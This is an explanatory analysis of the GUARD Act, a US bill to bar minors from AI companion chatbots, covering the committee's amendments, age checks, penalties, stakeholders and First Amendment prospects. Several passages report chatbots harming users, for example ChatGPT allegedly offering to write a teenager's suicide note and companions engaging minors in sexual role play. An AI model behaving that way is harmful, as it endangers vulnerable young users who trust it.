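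The committee vote and the introduction of the House companion both happened on April 30, but Medill dates them to April 29. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026), another version of the same Medill story, puts the vote on "Wednesday," which would also be April 29, though its photo caption has the right date.

Dates in May probably come from later paperwork, either Grassley's filing or the reported text, which the Government Publishing Office posted online on May 13.

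## What did the committee change in the text?

The biggest change is that the substitute requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions, while the introduced text required them for every AI chatbot.

The committee also redefined "AI companion," rewrote both crimes and raised the maximum fines from $100,000 to $250,000. It left the ban on minors using companions almost unchanged.

The table compares the introduced text with the substitute as printed in the reported bill. The reported version differs from the amendment Hawley offered only in small corrections, such as fixing a cross-reference that pointed to the wrong paragraph.

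| Provision | Introduced text | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | For every AI chatbot | For AI companions only |
| Test for a companion | What the chatbot is designed to do | How the chatbot behaves |
| Minors and companions | Banned | Banned |
| Who must comply | Anyone who owns, operates or offers a chatbot to people in the US | Anyone who offers a chatbot to consumers |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | Adds bank, device and app-store accounts backed by an ID |
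| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Notice about professional services | At the start and at regular intervals | Same |
| Who can commit the crimes | Anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot | Anyone who offers one to the public |
| Sexual content crime | The chatbot risks drawing minors into explicit conduct | The chatbot engages minors in it or shows them erotic material |
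| Self-harm and violence crime | Encouragement of anyone | Solicitation, inducement or coercion of minors |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney general's subpoena power | Yes | No |
| Federal regulations | Any needed to carry out the Act | No new requirements beyond the Act |
| Lawsuits by states | For court orders, not penalties | Same, but not over the crimes |
| Equally protective state laws | Stay in force | Same |
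| Severability clause | No | Yes |
| Start date | 180 days after enactment | Same |

### News reports that describe the old bill

Several outlets besides Medill described rules that the committee had just deleted. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that everyone would have to verify their age to use AI chatbots and that companies would face criminal penalties of up to $100,000.

The substitute would require people to prove their identity to use a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a companion. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act* (2026) warned that every American might have to prove their identity to use a chatbot, and reproduced a social media post claiming this would apply even to someone who wanted help with algebra.

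The error also affected the debate about the bill. The Fulcrum quoted Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, who objected that everyone using a chatbot would have to pass an age check. That was a fair criticism of the introduced text but not of the substitute.

The sexual content crime covers all chatbots, and the offender is whoever offers the chatbot to the public. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* described the companion ban correctly but presented this crime as one for AI companions.

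By contrast, Duball reported the new $250,000 figure. A story that mentions $100,000 fines or a reminder every 30 minutes is almost certainly describing the bill as introduced.

### Which chatbots count as companions?

Both texts start by defining an AI chatbot broadly, as software that accepts open-ended input in ordinary language, or in other forms such as images, and generates responses that nobody has fully scripted. Both also exempt software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose.

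The committee barely changed the definition of a chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned that the introduced text could cover Google's AI search summaries and research tools such as Perplexity. These products could still count as chatbots under the substitute. They would no longer need age checks, but they might have to tell users that they are not human.

The definition of a companion changed much more. Under the introduced text, a chatbot was a companion if it gave adaptive, human-like responses and its makers had designed it to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication, or interpersonal or emotional interaction. Nearly every modern chatbot gives human-like responses, so most disputes over whether a chatbot was a companion would have been about its design.

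The substitute asks how the chatbot behaves. It must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user," and it must do so in at least one of three ways:

- It keeps responding in a way that suggests affection for the user or attachment to them.
- It "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user."
- It keeps up at least one identity, persona or character, and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity."

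The committee's definition of a companion is narrower in most respects, but it drops the word "designed." Under the old text, a company could have defended a homework assistant by showing that it built the product for homework. That defense would be weaker now, because a chatbot could count as a companion based on behavior its makers never planned.

The definition also matters more now because it determines whether adults have to prove their age, as well as whether minors can use a chatbot. The introduced text required age checks for every chatbot, so the definition affected only minors' access.

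#### A shop's service bot

A bot that can only track parcels and process returns is entirely exempt. But many shops run their bots on general-purpose models, and some of those bots will respond to unrelated requests, such as writing a poem, which would make them chatbots under either text. The introduced text would have required customers to have an account and go through an age check before such a bot could help them with a refund.

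Under the substitute, a customer service bot needs an age check only if it is a companion, which it probably isn't. EFF sees a risk that it could count as one. In its response to the substitute, which Techdirt also ran as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), EFF pointed out that service bots increasingly recognize frustration and reply with empathy. A customer who writes "I'm so upset, this was my daughter's birthday present" has arguably made an emotional disclosure.

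That reading is possible but strained, because the bot also has to simulate a relationship or an emotional interaction, and an apology followed by a refund is a weak example of either. Giving the bot a name like Sophie wouldn't change much unless it also presented itself as a character or a social entity. The bill doesn't define "social entity," which leaves a little room for argument.

#### A role-play character app

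An app that lets a teenager chat every night with the same vampire boyfriend, as Character.AI does, is a companion under both texts. The vampire is a lasting character, presents himself as fictional and simulates a relationship. If he also declares his love, the app meets the definition in a second way.

Other uses of characters are harder to classify. Suppose a history app lets pupils question Benjamin Franklin. He is a persistent character, but answering questions about the American Revolution doesn't simulate a personal relationship. If he tutors one pupil all year, remembers her exams and asks how her weekend went, the app starts to look like a companion.

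#### A general assistant in which a 15-year-old confides

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a general-purpose AI assistant for homework. One night she tells it that she is lonely and thinks her friends hate her. The assistant replies that this sounds painful and asks what happened. The next evening she comes back to talk more.

She has made emotional disclosures and the assistant has engaged with them, but it hasn't declared any affection for her or claimed to be a character or a sentient being. Whether it counts as a companion therefore depends on whether its replies simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction.

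The clause on emotional disclosures requires no affection, persona or claim to be alive, so it seems to cover chatbots that become confidants without any of these, as Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT did. The text also lists "emotional interaction" as an alternative to a relationship, so a chatbot may not need to simulate a relationship to be covered.

The opposing argument is that treating an assistant as a companion because it gives sympathetic replies would defeat the purpose of the rewrite. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of children showed that confiding in an AI is common, so nearly every general assistant would qualify, and the age checks that the committee removed would return for almost everyone.

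The word "sustained" might also help a company, but it's unclear how much of the sentence it modifies. It clearly modifies "interpersonal relationship." If it also modifies "emotional interaction," then confiding in a chatbot on one bad evening wouldn't count, though weeks of it might.

The narrower reading is probably better, because the broader one would undo the committee's main change. But the narrower reading would leave some of the conversations that alarmed the senators outside the ban, and no committee report explains which result the senators wanted. The Fulcrum reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, but the text names no products, and a court could rule either way on whether ChatGPT is a companion.

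The definition also classifies a chatbot as a whole and doesn't specify how many conversations would make an assistant a companion. A company with millions of users can't know in advance which of them will confide in its assistant, so it could check everyone's age or train the assistant to cut emotional conversations short.

Cutting conversations short might keep a lonely teenager from becoming attached to a chatbot, but it might also leave a teenager in trouble with only a curt reply. The bill has no exception for crisis support and, unlike Husted's CHAT Act, doesn't require chatbots to refer anyone to a crisis line.

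*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes companions broadly, as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. The homework assistant might well qualify under that description, though it comes from ITIF rather than the bill.

### How the age checks would work

The substitute keeps the steps from the introduced text in the same order but applies them only to companions. A company would freeze its existing accounts, verify each user's age, classify the user as an adult or a minor, and re-verify "periodically," which the bill doesn't define. It would check new users the same way when they opened an account.

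Under the introduced text, a 16-year-old could have regained an ordinary chatbot account by completing these steps, because the ban covered only companions. The substitute would not affect her ordinary account but would keep her companion account closed until she turned 18.

#### Proving age

A method has to show "with reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult. The substitute lists five kinds of proof:

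- a government ID or another form of identification backed by authentic documents
- age information from an account at a bank or other financial institution, such as a credit card account
- age information from the account for a phone's or computer's operating system
- age information from an app-store account
- any other "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether someone is an adult

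The bank, device and app-store options count only if the user once gave that provider a verified ID.

EFF objects that the accepted methods still depend on a user's real-world identity, and that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank. The objection is strong for the four named methods but weaker for the fifth, which doesn't mention identity. A face scan that estimates age might qualify without revealing a name if it were accurate enough, though it would probably work better for a 50-year-old than for someone who just turned 18.

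The substitute also drops a rule from the introduced text that would have required every user to pass every method a company used. A company that accepted both IDs and face scans would have had to demand both from everyone. Under the substitute, a company could let each user choose.

Both versions bar companies from treating someone as an adult because they share an internet address or a device with an adult. Otherwise, a teenager on the family Wi-Fi might be treated as an adult because of a parent's account.

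Neither version specifies what happens to an adult who can't prove their age. The company has to classify each user as a minor or an adult, with no category for "unknown," and the bill provides no way to appeal a mistake. An adult who can't prove their age would probably have their account stay frozen.

#### Parents

ITIF notes that parents would have no way to give consent. EFF warns that if, for example, a parent deployed in the military set up an AI storyteller for a young child, the family could face intrusive age checks. If the storyteller counted as a companion, the child could not have an account, whatever checks the family completed.

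A parent could still verify their own age and then hand the phone to a child. The ban applies once a company's age check "determines that an individual is a minor," and a company that had correctly verified the parent might never learn that a child was using the account. Neither the parent nor the child would commit an offense under the bill, because its duties fall on companies.

#### Protecting the data

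Companies could collect only the personal data they needed to check a user's age or comply with the Act, and could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary for those purposes. They would have to encrypt the data whenever they transmitted it, and could not sell it or share it with any other entity.

The permission to keep data for compliance could matter a good deal, because a company that expects to re-verify its users or defend itself in court has a reason to keep its records. EFF pointed out that the periodic checks in the introduced text force companies either to store sensitive data or to collect it again, and the substitute doesn't solve that problem.

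The substitute extends the security rules to outside firms that companies hire to check ages. Hiring one wouldn't relieve a company of its own liability. The substitute also bars companies from using age-check firms with close ties to a "covered nation," a term in defense law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The bill lets companies hire outside firms to check users' ages, but it bars companies from sharing age data with "any other entity" and makes no exception for those firms. To be safe, a company might need users to send their documents directly to the checking firm, which would then tell the company only whether they had passed.

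### What chatbots would have to tell users

Every covered chatbot would still have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is an AI, but the committee removed the requirement to repeat this every 30 minutes.

The half-hourly reminder could have helped the people the bill is mainly meant to protect. Someone who uses a companion app from dinner until midnight would get one notice under the substitute and about a dozen under the introduced text. But a user who sees the same message that often may soon stop reading it.

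The committee kept the recurring notice that a chatbot does not provide professional services, such as a doctor's. The notice must also tell users to consult a licensed professional. A chatbot would have to disclose only once per conversation that it isn't a person.

The committee also kept the ban on posing as a licensed professional and the rule that companies must program a chatbot not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks if it is. A role-play character would have to answer honestly even to an adult who had passed an age check and wanted to keep up the fiction.

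### The two crimes

The penalty for both crimes is a fine, and neither version provides for prison.

The bill as introduced applied to anyone who designed, developed or made available an offending chatbot, which could have included an engineer, or a laboratory whose model another company had turned into an app. The substitute covers only a person or company that makes the chatbot publicly available. A laboratory that sells its model only to other businesses would probably not be covered. It's less clear whether posting a model online for anyone to download would count as making a chatbot publicly available.

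Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant acted "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that the chatbot behaved in the forbidden way. Reckless disregard usually means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

If a company's testers report that its chatbot writes sexual scenes for accounts registered to 14-year-olds, and the company releases it unchanged, there is a strong case that the company was at least reckless. A company that tested carefully, found nothing and fixed the first problem it heard about would be much harder to convict.

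#### Sexual content

The offense in the introduced text covered any chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to take part in sexually explicit conduct. Any competent developer knows that a general chatbot carries some risk of this, because no safeguard works every time. Read literally, the offense could have applied to nearly everyone in the industry.

Under the substitute, a violation would occur only if a chatbot actually engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or obscene material, erotically described or simulated such conduct to them, or gave them certain erotic material, including obscene images of child sexual abuse.

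The new offense is broader in one respect. The old wording covered getting a minor to do something, such as describing a sexual act or sending a picture. The substitute would cover a chatbot that sent a 13-year-old an explicit story and asked for nothing in return, which the old wording might not have covered.

The word "erotically" should help to protect sex education. A chatbot that explains contraception to a 16-year-old describes sex, but not erotically.

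Romantic conversation alone wouldn't be a crime either. Some of the "romantic or sensual" conversations that Meta's rules allowed could fail to qualify as sexually explicit conduct, which federal law defines with a list of specific acts. The companion ban would be more likely to stop those conversations.

#### Self-harm and violence

The introduced text made it a crime to offer a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury, or imminent physical or sexual violence. This provision didn't mention the user's age, so offering a chatbot that encouraged a 40-year-old's suicide could have led to a fine.

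The substitute limits the offense to chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to do these things, so the offense no longer protects adults. The substitute also adds homicide to the list and specifies that the violence must be unlawful.

The new verbs are also narrower. Adam Raine's father testified that ChatGPT offered to write Adam's suicide note. Prosecutors could plausibly call such an offer encouragement, but they would find it harder to show that the chatbot solicited or induced the suicide, because soliciting means asking for something and inducing means bringing it about.

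#### Knowing that a user is a minor

The committee's changes to the age checks also affect the bill's two crimes. Both now depend on what a chatbot does with minors, so a defendant must have known, or recklessly ignored, that minors were involved. The introduced text would have required every company to sort its users into adults and minors, but the substitute would not require a company with a general assistant to find out whether its users are minors.

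Such a company could more easily claim it didn't know that users were minors. Prosecutors would have to rely on other evidence, such as complaints from parents, school email addresses or chats in which users mention their age.

### What a violation could cost

The civil penalty, which is separate from the criminal fines, also rises to $250,000 "for each violation." It applies to companies that break the rules on accounts, age checks, notices or the companion ban. The bill says each violation "shall be considered a separate violation" but doesn't define what counts as one.

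A hypothetical company has 10,000 accounts on a companion app. On the day the law takes effect, the company neither freezes the accounts nor verifies anyone's age.

| How a court might count | Violations | Maximum under the introduced text | Maximum under the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure by the company | 1 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| One for each account | 10,000 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
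| Two for each account (not frozen, not verified) | 20,000 | $2 billion | $5 billion |

These are maximums, and a judge could award far less. The lowest would be a minor expense for a large technology company, but the others would ruin almost any small one. The text doesn't require judges to consider a company's size, the harm done or whether the violation was an honest mistake. It also doesn't specify whether each further day would be a new violation.

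EFF expects the uncertainty to make companies overcautious, and thinks small developers in particular may block young users or disable conversational features. That seems likely for products that might or might not meet the companion definition, since a company could break the law just by misjudging whether its product qualifies.

The criminal fines raise a similar problem. Because the offense is making a chatbot available, a company whose chatbot had engaged 50 minors in explicit role play might have committed one offense, with a maximum fine of $250,000. If a court counted an offense for each minor, the maximum would be $12.5 million.

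The civil rules also have a gap. The ban on minors applies only after an age check has identified someone as a minor, so a company that never checks anyone's age would break the age-check rules but, on a literal reading, might not break the ban.

### Who would enforce the rules

Only the US attorney general could seek the civil penalties. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, but only for an injunction, a court order to stop breaking the law. EFF's statement that both federal and state officials would enforce the fines is therefore wrong, and it was also wrong about the introduced text.

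The committee slightly narrowed the states' power to sue. The introduced text let states sue over any violation "of this Act," which might have included the bill's criminal provisions. The substitute lets them sue only over violations of the companion ban and the rules on accounts, age checks and notices. It still doesn't give families a right to sue.

The committee removed the attorney general's power, included in the introduced text, to issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and demand documents while investigating a company. Before filing a civil suit, the office would therefore have more trouble learning what a company knew, although it could demand evidence once the suit was under way. Prosecutors investigating crimes under the bill could still use a grand jury.

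The attorney general could still write regulations, but the regulations could not impose any requirement that the Act doesn't expressly authorize. They also could not address the development or general operation of AI systems beyond the Act's own duties and crimes. The attorney general might be able to explain what an "emotional disclosure" is, but a regulation that stretched the term to cover more chatbots would invite a lawsuit.

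### State laws and the start date

Neither the introduced nor the amended bill would affect the enforcement of state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. The clause has the same wording in both versions, though ITIF presents it as part of the newly amended bill. It doesn't expressly preserve weaker state laws, so ITIF slightly overstates its scope by describing it as a promise not to preempt state legislation.

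Comparing a state's protections with the GUARD Act's could be difficult. A state might, for example, let 16-year-olds use companions with a parent's consent but require the company to alert the parent when a child mentions suicide. That law would be weaker than the GUARD Act on access but stronger on alerts. The bill doesn't specify whether a court should judge the state law as a whole or one rule at a time.

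The committee added a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the Act in force if a court struck down part of it. For example, if a court found the age checks unconstitutional, the two crimes and the notices could survive.

The committee kept the 180-day delay before the Act takes effect. If the president signed it on January 1, companies would have to freeze their companion accounts on June 30. The Act would not require the attorney general to issue regulations by then, or at all, so companies might have to decide for themselves which of their chatbots were companions.

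## Who opposes the bill, and could it survive a court challenge?

Technology trade groups, digital rights organizations and several free-market think tanks oppose the GUARD Act. Bereaved parents, child-safety groups and a national association of trial lawyers support it. If the bill became law, the industry would almost certainly sue. The ban on minors using AI companions would be the hardest part to defend under the First Amendment, while the crime involving sexual content would be one of the easiest.

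### The opponents

NetChoice, a trade association that regularly sues over laws like this one, has led the industry's public opposition to the bill. Its members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Mollenkamp, in *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill*. In a letter to the Judiciary Committee on April 23, 2026, NetChoice (2026) called the bill unconstitutional and a danger to Americans' personal data. The letter cited permanent court orders against age-verification laws in Ohio, Arkansas and Louisiana, though Ohio has since won on appeal.

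Chamber of Progress, a policy group funded by the technology industry, criticized the bill as soon as Hawley introduced it, as MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Would Ban Chatbot 'Companions' For Minors* reported. The group still opposed the bill when the committee voted.

EFF has opposed both versions, though it credits the committee with narrowing the first. ITIF opposed the substitute in June. Two free-market think tanks had objected to the introduced text, the R Street Institute in *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* and the Reason Foundation in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. The American Civil Liberties Union has opposed age-verification bills in general, according to Mollenkamp.

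Most of the published criticism was written before the substitute, and some of it no longer applies. EFF's response to the new text and ITIF's article are the best sources on opponents' remaining objections.

### What the AI companies have said

No public statement for or against the GUARD Act has turned up from any of the main AI companies. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment after the committee vote. It also quoted Hawley as saying the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry," but didn't name any companies that took part.

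OpenAI has been much more willing to talk about other bills. It favored Cruz's chatbot bill, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). In May it endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that it has also backed a California bill on children and companion chatbots.

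NetChoice's letter isn't reliable evidence of OpenAI's position, because NetChoice also attacked the Cruz bill that OpenAI favored. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* points out that Google and OpenAI also belong to Chamber of Progress. These memberships show that the companies help pay for the opposition, but not what each company would accept.

In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported in September that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. If they take the same approach in Congress, they will probably focus on the bill's definition of a companion.

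Character.AI went furthest in practice. The day after the senators announced the bill, it said it would bar under-18s from its chatbots from November 25, 2025, Computer Weekly reported. That makes it harder for the industry to argue that a ban is unworkable. It doesn't settle whether the bill would survive a court challenge, because a company can choose to turn away customers even when the government couldn't order it to.

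### The supporters

The parents have been the bill's most effective advocates. Before the committee vote, Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees, and hundreds of other people signed the letter. Axios reported that the parents contrasted the GUARD Act with proposals that offer only the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" or leave most of the work to families. They didn't name Cruz's bill, but it would leave most of the work to families.

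The organizations supporting the bill have different reasons:

- **RAINN**, the anti-sexual-violence network, endorsed the bill at its introduction. RAINN warned that chatbots can imitate affection and trust in ways that make exploitation seem normal to children.
- **The National Center on Sexual Exploitation** likes the criminal penalties. National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* also urges support for Durbin's AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue.
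- **The Tech Oversight Project**, which campaigns against large technology companies, endorsed the bill on the day of the vote. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) argued that the notices that a chatbot isn't human would protect vulnerable adults as well.
- **Young People's Alliance**, a youth advocacy group, says companions isolate young people and weaken their communities.
- **The American Association for Justice**, which represents trial lawyers, wants companies held accountable, although the bill gives families no right to sue.

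The last two endorsed the House companion in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, was more cautious. In its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), it called the bill's introduction encouraging and promised to work with the sponsors.

Support from state officials is less specific to the bill. In August 2025, two months before the GUARD Act was introduced, a coalition of attorneys general warned AI companies about sexual and manipulative conversations with children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. No joint letter endorsing the bill has turned up. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, appeared with Hawley and Durbin in April.

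### The main objections, and the replies

#### Thieves would want the identity data

NetChoice argued that age checks would create a "massive honeypot" of personal information, and that every repeat check would give hackers another chance. It pointed to the European Union's new age-verification app, which it said security experts had hacked in two minutes.

NetChoice was writing about the introduced text. The substitute exposes far fewer people, though companion users would still face repeat checks.

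To address this risk, the bill limits what data companies may collect and keep, and forbids them to sell it. The bank and app-store options also help, because a user may be able to rely on an ID that another company has already checked. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since a company that keeps a scanned license for its next check can still lose it in a data breach.

Under either version of the bill, the companies or their contractors would check users' ages, so NetChoice was wrong to warn in its letter of "government bureaucrats" sifting through families' data.

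ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) proposes, as an alternative, an optional "child flag" that a parent sets once on a phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child, and adults would not have to prove their age. But apps would treat children as adults if their parents never set the flag, and these children may be the least supervised.

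#### Adults would lose their anonymity

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told Medill that age verification tends to become identity verification. She worried about political dissidents and people with sensitive medical questions. She was commenting on the bill as introduced. Under the substitute, most of those people could keep using an ordinary assistant without proving their age.

EFF makes the same argument about the substitute, predicting that some adults will give up companions to avoid the checks. Companions encourage people to confide in them, and someone who tells one about an affair or a drinking problem has good reason not to want the same company to have a copy of their license. A face scan might let them avoid giving their name.

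#### Teenagers would lose useful tools

Before the committee vote, EFF warned that a student could lose help with algebra and a teenager might be unable to return a purchase through a shop's chatbot. In *Congress Wants to Protect Kids Using AI*, Klein (2025) wrote that the introduced text appeared to allow school chatbots such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. The substitute makes both of EFF's examples less likely.

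Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress told Medill that a whole generation could miss out on AI skills. The bill leaves ordinary assistants open to minors, so this objection is weak unless companies bar minors from them out of caution.

ITIF has a better argument, because it defends AI companions themselves. It says teenagers use them for advice, emotional support and social practice, and that most treat them as tools. Common Sense Media's survey partly supports this, since only 9 percent of teenagers described a companion as a friend or best friend. ITIF also objects that the bill treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike and gives parents no say.

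The House sponsors reply that children should practice social skills with people. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said in an announcement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office that children's development needs "real-world interactions." On family choice, the parents respond in their letter that they had been told to supervise their children, and that they think the products were built to defeat supervision. Neither reply explains why a parent who has watched a shy 16-year-old benefit from an AI companion should be unable to allow it.

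#### Companies can't tell what counts as a companion

EFF raised this objection against both texts, and the clause on "emotional disclosures" leaves it with some force.

This objection is weaker against the bill's criminal provisions, because prosecutors must prove knowledge or reckless disregard. The civil rules don't similarly protect a company that honestly misjudges its product. The objection could also become a separate legal claim, because constitutional due process requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. NetChoice made that claim in March against a Connecticut bill on AI companions, objecting to phrases such as "reasonably foreseeable."

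### How the First Amendment would apply

#### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If a chatbot's replies aren't speech, Congress can regulate companion chatbots much as it regulates products such as car seats. The best-known ruling on the question comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case continue and said that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

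Conway left open whether AI-generated content is protected speech, and she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. Computer Weekly overstated the decision by describing it as a ruling that such content has no protection if it leads to foreseeable harm. Character.AI and Google settled a group of chatbot lawsuits in January 2026, as Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) reported. Garcia's was apparently among them, so a higher court is unlikely to answer the speech question in that case.

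Lawsuits like Garcia's also require a family to prove that a particular product caused harm, while the GUARD Act would keep minors away from every companion in advance, including ones that had never hurt anybody. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims in these lawsuits, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

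Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the government has a strong chance in court. He told Medill that AI companies have a "diluted" speech interest compared with social media companies. That is plausible, since nobody at Character.AI chooses the words a chatbot sends, but it does less to answer the users' claim. People have a right to read and listen as well as to speak, and a teenager typing to a chatbot is speaking too, so courts will probably apply the First Amendment in some form.

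#### Which test would a court use?

Courts review some speech restrictions more strictly than others, and the choice of test often decides the case. Most laws fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and many laws pass.

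Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech based on its content. NetChoice argued that the bill does this by attaching liability to a chatbot's "tone, style and perceived emotional connection." ITIF also says the bill is not content-neutral.

The government could argue that the bill regulates products that simulate a relationship, regardless of the opinions a chatbot expresses. The committee may have made that argument harder when it replaced a test of how a chatbot is designed with a test of how it behaves, because deciding whether a chatbot's responses suggest affection requires reading them.

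#### What the Supreme Court allowed for pornography

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The vote was 6-3. The Court reasoned in three steps:

1. States may keep minors from material that is obscene from a child's point of view, because minors have no First Amendment right to it.
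2. A state that may restrict the material may also check ages to enforce the restriction.
3. Adults do have a right to see much of this material, but they have no right to avoid showing their age first. The burden on them is incidental, so intermediate scrutiny is enough.

NetChoice described the decision as covering "illegal content," which isn't quite right because adults may lawfully view most of it. NetChoice was more accurate in calling the ruling narrow. The reasoning is based on speech that minors have no right to receive, and most conversations with an AI companion don't involve such speech.

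The ruling would help the GUARD Act most where a companion is sexual, because an app that sells erotic role play is a lot like the websites in the Texas case. It would help less with a chatbot that chats with a 15-year-old about her day, which doesn't resemble those websites.

#### Why friendship is harder to restrict

The obvious precedent for companions that aren't sexual is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down 7-2, in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia.

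Scalia found no American tradition of shielding children from violent stories and refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for minors. He also rejected the argument that games are different because the player takes part. The Court required proof that violent games caused harm, and California's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression.

Each of these points would be a problem for the GUARD Act. There is no tradition of keeping children from friendly conversation, whether with a person or a machine. Hawley told Fox News that a human who did what these chatbots do "would be in jail." That argument works for sexual grooming but not for friendship, since a human who befriends a lonely teenager commits no crime.

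The government does have better facts than California had. It can point to specific children who died after long conversations with chatbots, and to logs of what the chatbots wrote. A companion chatbot can also respond to one child for months, which no video game could do in 2011. In June 2025 the American Psychological Association warned that young people are likely to put heightened trust in AI characters that present themselves as friends or mentors.

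But a court would want to know how AI companions affect minors in general. Prinstein, the association's own witness, had told senators that the field desperately needed more research.

Less restrictive alternatives are a bigger problem for the bill. California's law failed even though it let parents buy the games for their children, and the GUARD Act doesn't allow parental consent. A judge would ask why Congress couldn't try a milder rule first, and NetChoice's lawyers could point to bills from the same Congress, such as Husted's on parental consent and suicide alerts or Cruz's on family accounts. The government would have to show that those measures wouldn't work. Doe's testimony about failed parental controls would help, but one family's experience is weak evidence for a national ban.

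### What courts have done since Paxton

Opponents of age checks feared that *Paxton* would spread beyond pornography, and lower courts disagree about whether it should. The main rulings of the past year concern social media and app stores:

- **Texas, December 2025.** Judge Robert Pitman blocked a law that required app stores to check ages and get parents' consent. The Texas Tribune reported that Pitman compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door. The law's author was Angela Paxton, whose letters Cornyn later presented at the GUARD Act markup.
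- **Virginia, February 2026.** A federal judge blocked limits on children's use of social media, according to Bissell, in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*.
- **Arkansas, April 2026.** Judge Timothy Brooks found that a law regulating minors' access to social media likely violated the First Amendment, as Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026) reported.
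- **Ohio, June 2026.** The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors, a decision that Mike Masnick attacked in a post on the Masnick and Gellis page at Techdirt.
- **Nebraska, June 2026.** Judge John Gerrard blocked age verification and parental consent for social media, but allowed a dashboard that lets parents see a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).
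- **California, August 2026.** Judge Edward Davila refused to block limits on personalized feeds for minors. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, turned down requests from TikTok, Meta, Google and YouTube.

None of these cases involved a chatbot law, and no court seems to have ruled on one yet. Most of the decisions are also preliminary, which means the judges were predicting who would win, and an appeal could change the result.

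The Texas ruling shows that sympathy for the cause may count for little. Pitman blocked the law even though he acknowledged the harm that children can suffer online, including suicides after conversations with chatbots, according to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025).

Ohio's victory in the Sixth Circuit helps the GUARD Act's defenders most, because appeals court decisions bind the trial courts below them. But the Sixth Circuit covers only four states, and Ohio's law lets younger teenagers join a platform if a parent agrees. A court could uphold that law and still reject a ban that applies even when parents consent.

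The California ruling might help answer whether chatbot output is speech. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that Davila treated personalized feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as the platforms' own expression. Companion chatbots also adapt to their users, but the comparison is limited because a feed arranges existing posts and a chatbot writes new sentences.

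In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent while a lawsuit continued, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) notes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

### Which parts would probably survive?

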